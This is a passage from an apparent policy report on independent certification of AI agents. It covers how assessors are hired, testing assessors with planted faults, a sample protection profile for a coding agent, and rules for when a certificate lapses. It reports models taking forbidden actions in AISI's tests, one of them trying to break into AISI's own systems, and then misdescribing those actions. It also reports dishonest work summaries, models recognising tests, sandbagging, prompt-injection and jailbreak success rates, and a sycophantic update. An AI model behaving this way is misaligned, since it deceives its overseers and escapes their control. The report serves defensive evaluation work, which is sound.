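Secrecy is another difficulty. Gujarat's auditors could measure a factory's smoke and wastewater without learning trade secrets, but an AI assessor may need to see a developer's unreleased models or security plans. Gujarat also had 34 audit firms working in the trial's second year, and they offered more capacity than the treatment group needed. If only three or four specialist firms could assess AI developers, a random draw could easily give a developer the same assessor again soon.

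### How much an assessor needs to see

Developers resist giving access to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading an input and giving an answer. To measure how much this access helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small AI systems to act as auditors and varied how much of the model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had.

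More queries and computing power helped auditors more than internal access did when they estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting manipulation, in which the developer reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. For detecting lies by large language models, access to the activity of a single layer gave most of the benefit. The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial agents.

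An assessor's access should depend on the claim being checked. An assessor who wants to know how often an agent makes wrongful refunds may mainly need permission to run thousands of attempts. One who suspects that the developer has substituted a better-behaved model needs to inspect the system's internals. The scheme, not the developer, should set the minimum access for each kind of claim, and the assessor should be able to ask for more. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

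Publication needs a similar rule. A developer has good reason to remove details that would help an attacker, but it should not decide alone which details those are. METR once reviewed the uncut version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. Certification could require every assessor to make such a statement.

### Five ways to hire an assessor

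The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals including private verification organisations, government approval and assessors placed inside companies. It warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. No experiment has compared such arrangements for AI, so the entries below are judgements based mainly on other fields.

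| Arrangement | Incentives | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Poor, because the assessor wants the next contract | Good if the developer wants it | Easy to protect, and easy to abuse | Fast | Moderate, paid by the developer |
| Buyer or insurer hires | Good for losses that the buyer or insurer bears | Good only for large buyers and insurers | Difficult, with many outsiders seeking access | Slow if each buyer starts afresh | High if buyers repeat the same tests |
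| A pool assigns | Good if developers do not control the pool | Limited by the number of qualified firms | Manageable under a standard contract | Moderate | Moderate, shared through a levy |
| A government institute tests | No fee at stake, but some political pressure | Strongest on weapons and cyberattacks | Good, including for classified information | Prone to queues | Paid by taxpayers |
| A resident team stays inside | Depends on who appoints and can dismiss the team | Deep knowledge of one developer | Good, because material stays on site | Fast once the team is in place | High |

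**The developer hires the assessor.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, presents outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a complement to internal work, for use "where appropriate". That is sensible if a developer wants advice, but it is a weak basis for a certificate because the developer also judges when an assessment is appropriate. Standard contracts and public disclosure of fees would help, but Gujarat's original scheme also had rules against misconduct, and its auditors still reported what their clients wanted.

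**The buyer or insurer hires the assessor.** Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention. But an insurer has a financial interest only in the losses it covers, and a policy may exclude harm to the public or cap the payout. Small buyers cannot afford a proper test. If 200 of them each paid $50,000 to test the same agent, most of the $10 million would go to repeated work. A large buyer would do better to spend its money testing its own installation.

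**A pool assigns the assessor.** Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Pooling would stop an assessor's income from depending on one client. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so if it also ran the fund, assessors would have reason to please the developers as a group. People from outside the industry should control the fund and the draw that assigns assessors. The draw should include only assessors with no conflict of interest and the right skills for the job, since an expert on biological weapons may know little about payment software.

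Another weakness of a voluntary pool is that a developer that expects to fail under a strict assessor can stay out. Gujarat could assign auditors because a court had made audits compulsory. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards and compared ways to enforce such standards on AI developers. They expected standards set by law to produce the best compliance but burden companies most, and industry-led certification to produce weaker compliance. Where joining is voluntary, large buyers could put some pressure on developers to join by accepting only certificates from the pool.

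**A government institute tests.** Some tests require secret knowledge of weapons or of other countries' hackers, and governments will not give that knowledge to every commercial laboratory. Government testers also do not need the developer's fee. The Orange Book evaluators did not need vendors' fees either, but vendors waited years for them. An institute may also come under pressure from ministers who want to attract AI companies. Institutes in different countries could check each other's work by repeating tests, if they use similar methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators shared guidance from nine countries and the European Union.

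**A resident team works inside the developer.** Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outsiders with more independence but less access. Residents can watch how a developer makes decisions and notice changes between formal audits. But they also socialise with the people they assess, and may hope to work for them. The Huawei centre limited these pressures by giving government officials control over senior appointments and sending its findings directly to customers. Without similar protections, a resident team may come to function as one of the developer's own departments.

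For most agents, a pool looks like the best way to choose who runs the tests behind a certificate. It handles both selection and payment, and many buyers can share the result. A government institute should run the few tests that need classified knowledge. Resident teams make sense only at the largest developers, where models and safeguards change so often that a yearly visit would miss too much.

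### Testing assessors with planted faults

None of these arrangements guarantees competent work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would reveal disagreement. But two auditors trained in the same methods may overlook the same fault. A test with a known answer avoids that problem.

Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with access to the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. A certification scheme could regularly test its assessors in a similar way.

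Suppose the scheme's staff build several copies of an agent that handles refunds. One copy follows instructions hidden in an attached invoice. Another ignores its refund limit when a customer splits a claim into several messages. The staff remove a failed run from a third copy's test records. Some copies have no planted fault. A cooperating company submits all the copies to assessors under ordinary contracts without revealing the test, as researchers did with faulty online shops. The scheme then compares each assessor's report with the list of planted faults.

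To make such a test fair, the scheme should follow a few rules:

- Every assessor agrees when it joins that unannounced tests may happen, and receives its normal fee for them.
- Each fault falls within the scope of the contract, and a separate team has already found it with the same access and in the same time.
- The faults vary in difficulty and resemble ones that have occurred in real agents.
- Assessors lose marks for false alarms on the clean copies, so they cannot score well by reporting everything. They gain credit for real faults that nobody planted.
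- The test agents have no access to real customers or money.
- An assessor can see the evidence and appeal before the scheme publishes its score or suspends it.

The scheme should not judge an assessor on only a few faults. Suppose a good assessor finds 90% of such faults and a weak one finds 60%, with each fault found or missed independently of the others. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, the good assessor passes 93% of the time, but the weak one passes 17% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the good assessor passes 96% of the time and the weak one 5%. The scheme could spread the 20 faults over a year or two and retire each fault once assessors are likely to have heard of it.

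An assessor could do well on planted faults and still miss a kind of fault that the staff had not thought of. It could also find a serious fault but understate it in the report, so the scheme should score the report's wording and final verdict as well as the discovery.

### Too few assessors, with too many ties

A serious objection is that few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety, with roughly 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many other experts own shares in the developers, and former employees could not always sell theirs quickly because several of these companies were private. A strict ban on conflicts of interest might exclude many of the qualified people.

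The shortage is probably less severe for ordinary agents than for whole developers. A competent security tester can learn to attack a refund agent without knowing how to train a frontier model. Britain had 524 companies in AI assurance in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though firms that assess other companies' systems made up a fairly small part of the market.

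Better pay would help attract and keep people. In Gujarat, the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one properly, so a pool should base its fees on the work required instead of taking the lowest bid. Brundage and colleagues also want the body that oversees auditors to pay more than government salaries, because it has to compete with a lucrative industry for staff.

Conflict-of-interest rules can be strict for the people who make the final judgement and looser for specialists. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would only require others on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical job under someone else's supervision. India's new rules also bar auditors from examining their own work or a company whose environmental plan they prepared. A similar rule for agents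 would bar anyone who helps a vendor fill the gaps in its safeguards from testing them for the certificate.

Limits on income from a single client are harder to apply. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An assessor that worked equally for the six companies in the White House accord, and for nobody else, would receive about 17% of its fees from each. Paying assessors from a pool would largely remove this problem, because no single developer could take its share of the fees elsewhere.

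Training could increase the number of competent assessors over a few years. Brundage and colleagues propose short courses and accreditation for university researchers, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. People without full accreditation could do limited tasks within a team. Trainees could also practise on retired planted-fault agents and learn which faults they had missed. Until there are enough competent assessors, a scheme should certify fewer agents, starting with those that can do the most damage, rather than shorten the tests.

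## What a protection profile for an AI agent would contain

A protection profile sets the requirements and tests for a whole class of products in advance, so that different assessors' results can be compared. Without a profile, one competent assessor may attack an agent for a day through its chat window, while another attacks the same agent for a month through the files it reads.

A profile for agents would follow the usual order, from threats and assumptions to objectives and then requirements. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds that the profile's writers should divide the objectives between the product and the people and systems around it.

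### Drafts under way

No finished profile for agents appears to exist, but several groups are working on related documents. The agenda of the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome (ICCC, 2026) included several proposals for certifying AI products. Ilyes Azouani of the French company CLR Labs presented a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), evaluators using this profile would apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific parts of a product. The profile takes its definitions of those parts from a draft European standard, prEN 18282. According to the German standards body's entry for that draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal.

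France's ANSSI set up a working group in 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the resulting methods as generic, not designed for any particular use. Generic methods can cover new products quickly, but they leave each laboratory to work out the tests that depend on what a product does, and the results of those tests start to differ between laboratories.

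In the United States, NIST plans guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, each document will be an "overlay", which adapts NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. In October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) offered only an outline for predictive AI, the kind that screens job applications or loan requests. NIST also has a draft "Cyber AI Profile" (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), but "profile" has a different meaning there. Inside Privacy describes the draft as guidelines for managing an organisation's cybersecurity risk, so a laboratory could not use it to test a product.

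### A coding agent as an example

Suppose a vendor sells companies a coding agent that can read their source code repositories, run commands in an isolated workspace, and open change requests, which are proposed edits that an employee must approve. The profile below for such agents, including its numbers, is made up for illustration and is not a draft from any standards body.

The scope would cover the exact version of the model, the vendor's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, its permissions, and the software that monitors it. A laboratory that tested only the model would risk what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means judging a whole system by one component. For example, a model that is harmless when it can only read one repository could be dangerous if it had an administrator's password.

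The profile's three assumptions are that the company keeps the computer hosting the workspace up to date, that its administrators do not widen the agent's permissions beyond a stated limit, and that a qualified employee reads each change request before approving it. The table summarizes the rest of the profile.

| Threat | Objective | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions hidden in files | Text in a file cannot make the agent do something its user did not ask for | The agent does not obey instructions it finds in files, and its workspace holds no passwords and can reach only approved internet addresses | The laboratory plants hostile text in realistic repositories, runs 5,000 set attacks, spends 20 days devising new ones, and counts unauthorised actions |
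| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | The agent can affect only what the company has approved | A separate program checks every command and blocks any that the permissions do not allow | The laboratory sends forbidden commands straight to that program, and gives the agent tasks it cannot finish within its permissions |
| False reports of its own work | An employee can see what the agent really did | Ordinary software, not the model, attaches a record of commands and test results to each change request | The laboratory sets tasks that cannot succeed and compares the agent's summaries with the records |
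| Interference with monitoring | Administrators can see what is happening and stop it | The agent cannot edit the records, and an administrator can halt it within ten seconds | The laboratory tries to alter the records through the agent, and halts it during long tasks |

A full profile would need more rows, for instance on agents that write insecure code by mistake.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found good evidence for the second and third threats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed in its cybersecurity tests attempted actions that the task's rules did not allow. In one case, staff had made a task impossible by setting it up wrongly, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. When AISI later asked models about such actions,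 the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, but an employee who relied on such an answer would still be misinformed about what the agent had done.

Newer models may report their work more honestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's test results, 4.6% of a newer model's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at 4.6%, about 46 of every 1,000 summaries on similar tasks would be dishonest, so the profile requires a record that the model does not write.

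The separate program in the second row follows an idea from Seth Nielson of the American company Crimson Vista. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) points out that Common Criteria testing assumes a product will respond the same way each time to the same input, and language models do not. Nielson proposes treating the model as an untrusted part and certifying the predictable "mediator" components around it. The mediators do much the same job as the reference monitor of the 1970s and, like it, must be small, tamper-proof and impossible to bypass.

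Available agents do not always meet those conditions. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four widely used open-source agents. Several protections failed against attackers of modest ability, and operating the agents safely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. But established techniques from operating system security could reduce many of the weaknesses, so a profile could reasonably require those techniques now.

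A mediator cannot determine whether a permitted action is a good one. If hostile text causes the agent to hide a weakness in an otherwise useful change request, the mediator will let the request through, because the agent is allowed to open it. The company then depends on the employee who reads the request to catch the weakness.

### How one assumption can make the certificate meaningless

If the vendors who help write the profile add a fourth assumption, that all the files the agent reads come from trusted authors, the first row of the table no longer applies. The agent can then earn a high assurance level on the other three rows, much as Windows 2000 was certified for use among friendly users.

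Hardly any buyer could make that assumption true. Most companies' repositories include open-source code written by strangers, and a coding agent also reads the error messages and documentation that come with it. An attacker would need to change only one file in a popular package.

To prevent this, the profile's writers could accept an assumption only if an ordinary buyer can make it true and check that it stays true. A company can check whether its computers are up to date, but it can't check the intentions of everyone who contributed to the code it uses.

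The assumption that an employee reads the change requests is harder to judge. It is realistic if the agent opens five requests a day. If the agent opens 150, and each takes ten minutes to read properly, the company needs 25 hours of review every day, which is more than three full-time employees can do. Many companies would start approving requests unread. The profile should therefore state the largest number of daily requests per reviewer for which the certificate holds, and the agent should stop opening new ones at that limit.

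### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent resists all 5,000 of the set attacks in the first row. That does not show that it never fails. If it fails in a fraction p of such attacks, and the attacks are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

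If an agent passes 5,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which allows up to 600 failures in a million comparable attempts. If 1,000 companies used the agent and each faced ten such attempts a day, it could fail six times a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the laboratory would need three million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on the laboratory reporting every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.06% has a 5% chance of a clean run, so a vendor that could quietly start again after each failure would have a 64% chance of at least one clean run in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). If the vendor repairs a fault, the laboratory has to restart the count with attacks the vendor has not seen.

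The tests must also be independent for the bound to hold. Many of AIUC-1's test scenarios are variations on the same attack. If 5,000 attacks consist of 100 ideas with 50 wordings each, and the agent's response depends only on the idea, the laboratory has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported them, show how misleading a single attack success rate can be. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt-injection attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded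 by the 20th attempt. Some attacks apparently worked quickly while others kept failing, so a buyer could not tell from the first-attempt rate or the coding environment's bound what a persistent attacker could do. A profile should require separate figures for each way into the agent, after one attempt and after many.

### Why the bound fails against attackers who adapt

The 3/n rule assumes that future attacks resemble a random sample of the tests, but attackers do not choose at random. An attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it, and nearly every later attempt may succeed, even if only a tiny fraction of possible wordings work.

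In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Ross Anderson gives a calculation that shows how large the attacker's advantage is. A product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker's small team can do 10,000 hours of testing a year, and the defender can do 100 million. In a year they find:

- attacker: 1,000,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 bugs
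- defender: 1,000,000 × 100,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 bugs

The defender has found a tenth of all the bugs, so the chance that they have found any particular one of the attacker's ten is 10%. The chance that they have found all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. On average they have found one, and there is a 35% chance that they have found none (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The attacker needs only one bug that the defender missed, so 10,000 times as much work is not enough. Anderson adds that the defender would probably send the vendor so many reports that the vendor would stop fixing bugs.

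He calls the example simplified and points out that real flaws are related. If most of them come from one kind of mistake, a single design change can remove them together. For the coding agent, this makes the separate program and the empty workspace more valuable than testing another 5,000 attacks. A hijacked agent with no passwords and no route to the open internet can't send out the company's secrets, whatever wording the attacker uses.

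Open-ended attacks are still necessary to test whether the design has removed a kind of flaw. Anderson argues that people who want a product to pass make poor testers. NASA paid contractors a bonus for each bug they found in the code for crewed space flights. The scheme, rather than the vendor, could pay similar bonuses for the profile's 20 days of new attacks.

The laboratory should then report how much effort its best attack took. An international project, ISO/IEC 25959, aims to rate attacks on AI systems by the effort they require, as smart-card laboratories do for chips. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the editors are still developing realistic scenarios, including some for language models and agents, and may later check the ratings against a sample product. They will need to account for how easily an attack can be repeated, because copying an attack on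 a chip takes equipment and skill each time, while anyone can paste a hostile sentence into another file. An agent's rating could therefore drop sharply as soon as someone publishes a sentence that works.

### A product that may recognise the test

A payment terminal behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a shop unless its maker built it to cheat, but a language model may detect a test and behave differently even though nobody designed it to.

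Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. But *EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

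The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias it was measuring. In the same experiments, most models showed few signs of suspecting a test unless they were told.

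Test recognition weakens the statistical bound even if it affects only some of the tests. Suppose the coding agent recognises 4,000 of the 5,000 attacks as tests and behaves more safely on those. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the laboratory would not know which ones they were. The bound therefore rises from 0.06% to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million.

When a model fails a test, the result is usually still informative, as the misconduct in AISI's tests was. But Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly when it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. AISI also acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its current method might not catch.

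A profile can reduce the problem of models recognising tests by requiring tasks drawn from real repositories, a measurement of how often the model recognises them as tests, and a comparison between the agent's behaviour in the laboratory and its records from consenting customers. The laboratory should also be free to withhold a verdict, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6. The most dependable remedy is to base as much of the certificate as possible on components that cannot recognise a test. For example, the laboratory can send a forbidden command straight to the program that checks permissions, so that the result does not depend on the model.

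### Which safety claims a profile suits

Developers' safety claims concern safeguards, capabilities, tendencies and company procedures, and a profile suits some of these much better than others.

| Claim, from best fit to worst | Example for the coding agent | What a profile can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard works | The agent cannot reach unapproved internet addresses | Whether the safeguard resists set attacks and a stated amount of new ones | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
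| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model cannot break into a well-defended network | Whether it failed set tasks with stated tools, time and expert help | Whether better tools or more effort would have succeeded |
| The model tends to behave well | The agent reports its work honestly | How often it did so in listed situations | Situations outside the list, and the effect of recognising a test |
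| The company followed its procedures | The vendor tested the final version before release | Little, beyond requiring dated records | Whether the records are true and complete |

Safeguards suit a protection profile best because the laboratory can attack them directly, and some, such as the block on internet addresses, work independently of the model. A claim that the model lacks an ability is harder to settle, because the tests may be too weak to reveal it or the model may deliberately underperform, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. A profile can at least require every laboratory to put the same effort into looking for the ability. For a coding agent built on another company's model, the laboratory could sensibly rely on the model developer's assessment of dangerous abilities and test only what the agent's tools add.

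For tendencies, the certificate should give a rate and the situations in which the laboratory measured it. Another laboratory can check the claim that an agent misreported 12 of 2,000 failed tasks, but not the claim that the agent is honest. Claims about procedures mostly belong in a company audit, though a profile for agents could borrow the Common Criteria's checks on how a vendor develops and delivers its product.

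### Fixed tests in a young field

It may be too early to write a protection profile for agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptographers can use formal models to prove that a protocol is secure, but no equivalent exists for agents. The writers of a profile would therefore have little theory for deciding which tests matter. They might require defences only against current attacks, leaving vendors with no reason to prepare for new ones. Once several products hold a certificate, their makers also have a reason to resist harder tests.

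But without common tests, buyers can learn very little from the results. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model used to produce the real-use records accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change the models' ranking. Questions that worked well on one model did little better than chance on others. These researchers were trying to measure the same thing fairly, whereas vendors who choose their own tests have an incentive to report the coding environment with no successful attacks and leave out the graphical interface.

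The profile's scope, its rule for assumptions, the main threats and the way laboratories report results should change slowly so that buyers can compare agents. Hostile text, for example, will still be a threat to coding agents in two years, whatever form it takes. The attacks used in testing should change every few months. A group of laboratories, vendors and outside researchers could maintain them as a shared catalogue, as smart-card experts do, with some attacks kept secret from vendors. Each certificate would name the edition of the catalogue that the laboratory used. When a new edition came out, laboratories could test a few agents with both the old and new editions, so that buyers could tell whether better results came from a better agent or an easier test.

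On balance, the case for writing a profile now is stronger than the case for waiting, provided the profile is narrow. Coding agents are a good place to start because they do similar work for many buyers and ordinary software can record most of what they do. The writers could have two laboratories try a draft on each of ten agents already on sale, then drop or rewrite any test on which the laboratories disagreed by more than chance would explain.

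## When an agent's certificate should lapse

A laboratory tests one version of an agent, and the vendor may release a new one the following week. A certification scheme therefore needs rules for which later versions a certificate covers and when it lapses.

### What can change after the test

The vendor controls only some of the changes, as a coding agent shows.

| What changes | Example | Who causes it |
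|---|---|---|
| Model | A retrained version replaces the one tested | The model's developer |
| Instructions | A new line tells the agent to keep its answers short | The vendor |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool that edits a database | The vendor or the customer |
| Permissions | The agent can reach more internet addresses | The customer's administrator |
| Memory | The agent stores a false note from a hostile file and relies on it later | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
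| Surrounding software | An update discards part of the conversation before the model sees it | The vendor or its suppliers |
| Users | People who cannot read code start approving the agent's work | The customer |
| Known attacks | Someone publishes a sentence that hijacks the agent | Outsiders |

An agent's memory is hard to track because it changes without anyone releasing an update. If 1,000 customers use the same version for a month, they may end up with 1,000 slightly different agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends saving copies of an agent's memory so that staff can restore an earlier one. It also recommends monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports. The certificate should at least state whether the laboratory tested the agent with an empty memory.

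### Updates that made deployed systems worse

Three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it worse for some users in March and April 2026, though none affected the service that runs the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March the company reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, to cut delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the agent forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction limiting the length of replies.

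The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The length limit had passed weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests, run after users complained, revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but a change that weakened a safeguard could get through the same way.

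OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI suspects the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Restoring the old version took about a day.

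A change to an agent's instructions can be enough reason for its certificate to lapse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counts three incidents that year in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with modified instructions.

### When the tested version is not the released one

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model did well on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to compare their answers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its rules and added the version Meta had released to the public.

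Testers can also receive an unfinished model without anyone intending to mislead them. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later one succeeded in six. Chance could explain that gap, but the later checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

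AISI took six hours to find a technique that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request it tried. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards after this test, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Developers can avoid such gaps by giving evaluators the final checkpoint, as OpenAI did for METR (2026) with GPT-5.6 Sol.

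### Four tested versions out of 52

Suppose a vendor updates an agent every week, and a laboratory tests it at the start and then every three months, as AIUC-1 requires. The laboratory tests four of the year's 52 versions, those from weeks 1, 14, 27 and 40. If each of the other 48 updates independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%.

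Quarterly tests also miss faults that come and go. The three Claude Code problems lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. A test on a random day of a 91-day quarter would have had a 37%, 16% and 4% chance, respectively, of taking place during each problem, and even then it might not have detected it.

A laboratory cannot fully test every version. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A vendor that releases weekly would issue about four more versions in that time.

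### Four rules for ending a certificate

| Rule | Scheme that tried it | How a vendor can game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | FIPS 140, for encryption modules | Make risky changes just after the test | Repeat tests of products that have not changed |
| Retest after defined changes | Common Criteria, through assurance continuity | Call a major change minor, or split it into small ones | Expert review of each change, and delay |
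| Continuous monitoring with automatic suspension | Website security seals | Recognise the monitor and treat it better than customers | Constant testing, and false alarms |
| Certify the process for making changes | ISO 27001 | Keep good records for the auditor and skip steps elsewhere | Regular audits and record-keeping |

**Fixed expiry.** *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government unit RTAU, found that the more detailed a certification is, the less time it may remain valid. An agent's certificate has to be detailed to be useful, so it will go out of date quickly. A yearly expiry date is still worth having, because it forces a full test against current attacks even if the vendor has changed nothing.

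**Defined changes.** This rule depends on which changes the scheme counts, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification of an AI system. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes a lightweight check whenever an agent's set of tools changes. It compares the tools that the agent's search step shortlists before and after the update, and a full evaluation follows only if the shortlists differ by more than a threshold.

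A vendor could stay under any such threshold by changing the agent gradually. If each weekly version is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, the agent can get 5 points worse in a year without triggering a retest. The scheme should compare each release with the last fully assessed version, not with the previous week's.

**Continuous monitoring.** Outsiders are getting better at detecting when a model has changed. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by the tools it chooses in set situations, and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested. But a provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals this, and that honest providers also run the same model with different settings. Detecting a different model also doesn't show whether it is less safe.

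False alarms make fully automatic suspension risky. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of wrongly suspending a sound agent at least once a year. Requiring an independent second test to confirm the result cuts that to under 4%.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes certifying that a product is continuously tested with attacks and repaired, rather than that it was secure on a certain date. Such a certificate would stay true for longer, but a buyer would learn from it only that someone keeps looking for faults, not how many remain, so it would have to come with the latest test results.

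Faulty updates at both OpenAI and Anthropic passed several stages of review, so an auditor who certified the process by confirming that staff had followed every step would have missed the problem. Process audits are more useful for checking specific promises. For example, Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and an auditor could compare the list of changes with the test records.

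### A combined rule

The four rules have different weaknesses, so a scheme for agents could combine them:

- The vendor logs every release, with the model version and a fingerprint of the instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software. Customers can look up the version they run.
- The assessor runs automatic tests on every release, through an ordinary customer account.
- A new model, or a permission beyond those already assessed, requires a full reassessment before the certificate covers it.
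- The certification body suspends the certificate after a serious incident.
- The certificate expires after a year in any case.

If the model runs on another company's servers, the vendor cannot take its fingerprint. The log then has to use the developer's version name for the model, which the assessor can check with a method such as AgentProv.

The automatic tests have to be affordable. If one attack on a coding agent costs $1 in computing, running 5,000 on every weekly release costs $260,000 a year. Running a random 500 each week would cost $26,000 a year, but even if the agent resisted all 500, its failure rate could be as high as 0.6%. Small declines are harder still to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing that an agent's success rate had fallen from 80% to 77%, the assessor would need about 2,900 tasks on each version. Weekly tests would catch serious breakages, while slow declines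 would show up only in results pooled over many weeks or in the yearly assessment.

There is little evidence yet that automatic tests can safely renew a certificate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) found only sparse direct evidence for automatically recertifying AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond. A new scheme should fully assess a random sample of the releases that passed its automatic tests, and publish how often the full assessments disagreed with the tests.

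### Three changes to a coding agent

Suppose the coding agent from the example protection profile holds a certificate.

First, the vendor adds an instruction to keep summaries under 100 words. The model and permissions stay the same, so the release needs only the automatic tests. Suppose they show that the shorter summaries leave out failed tests more often. The vendor withdraws the instruction, and the earlier version remains certified. If the release had passed, the certificate would have covered it the same day.

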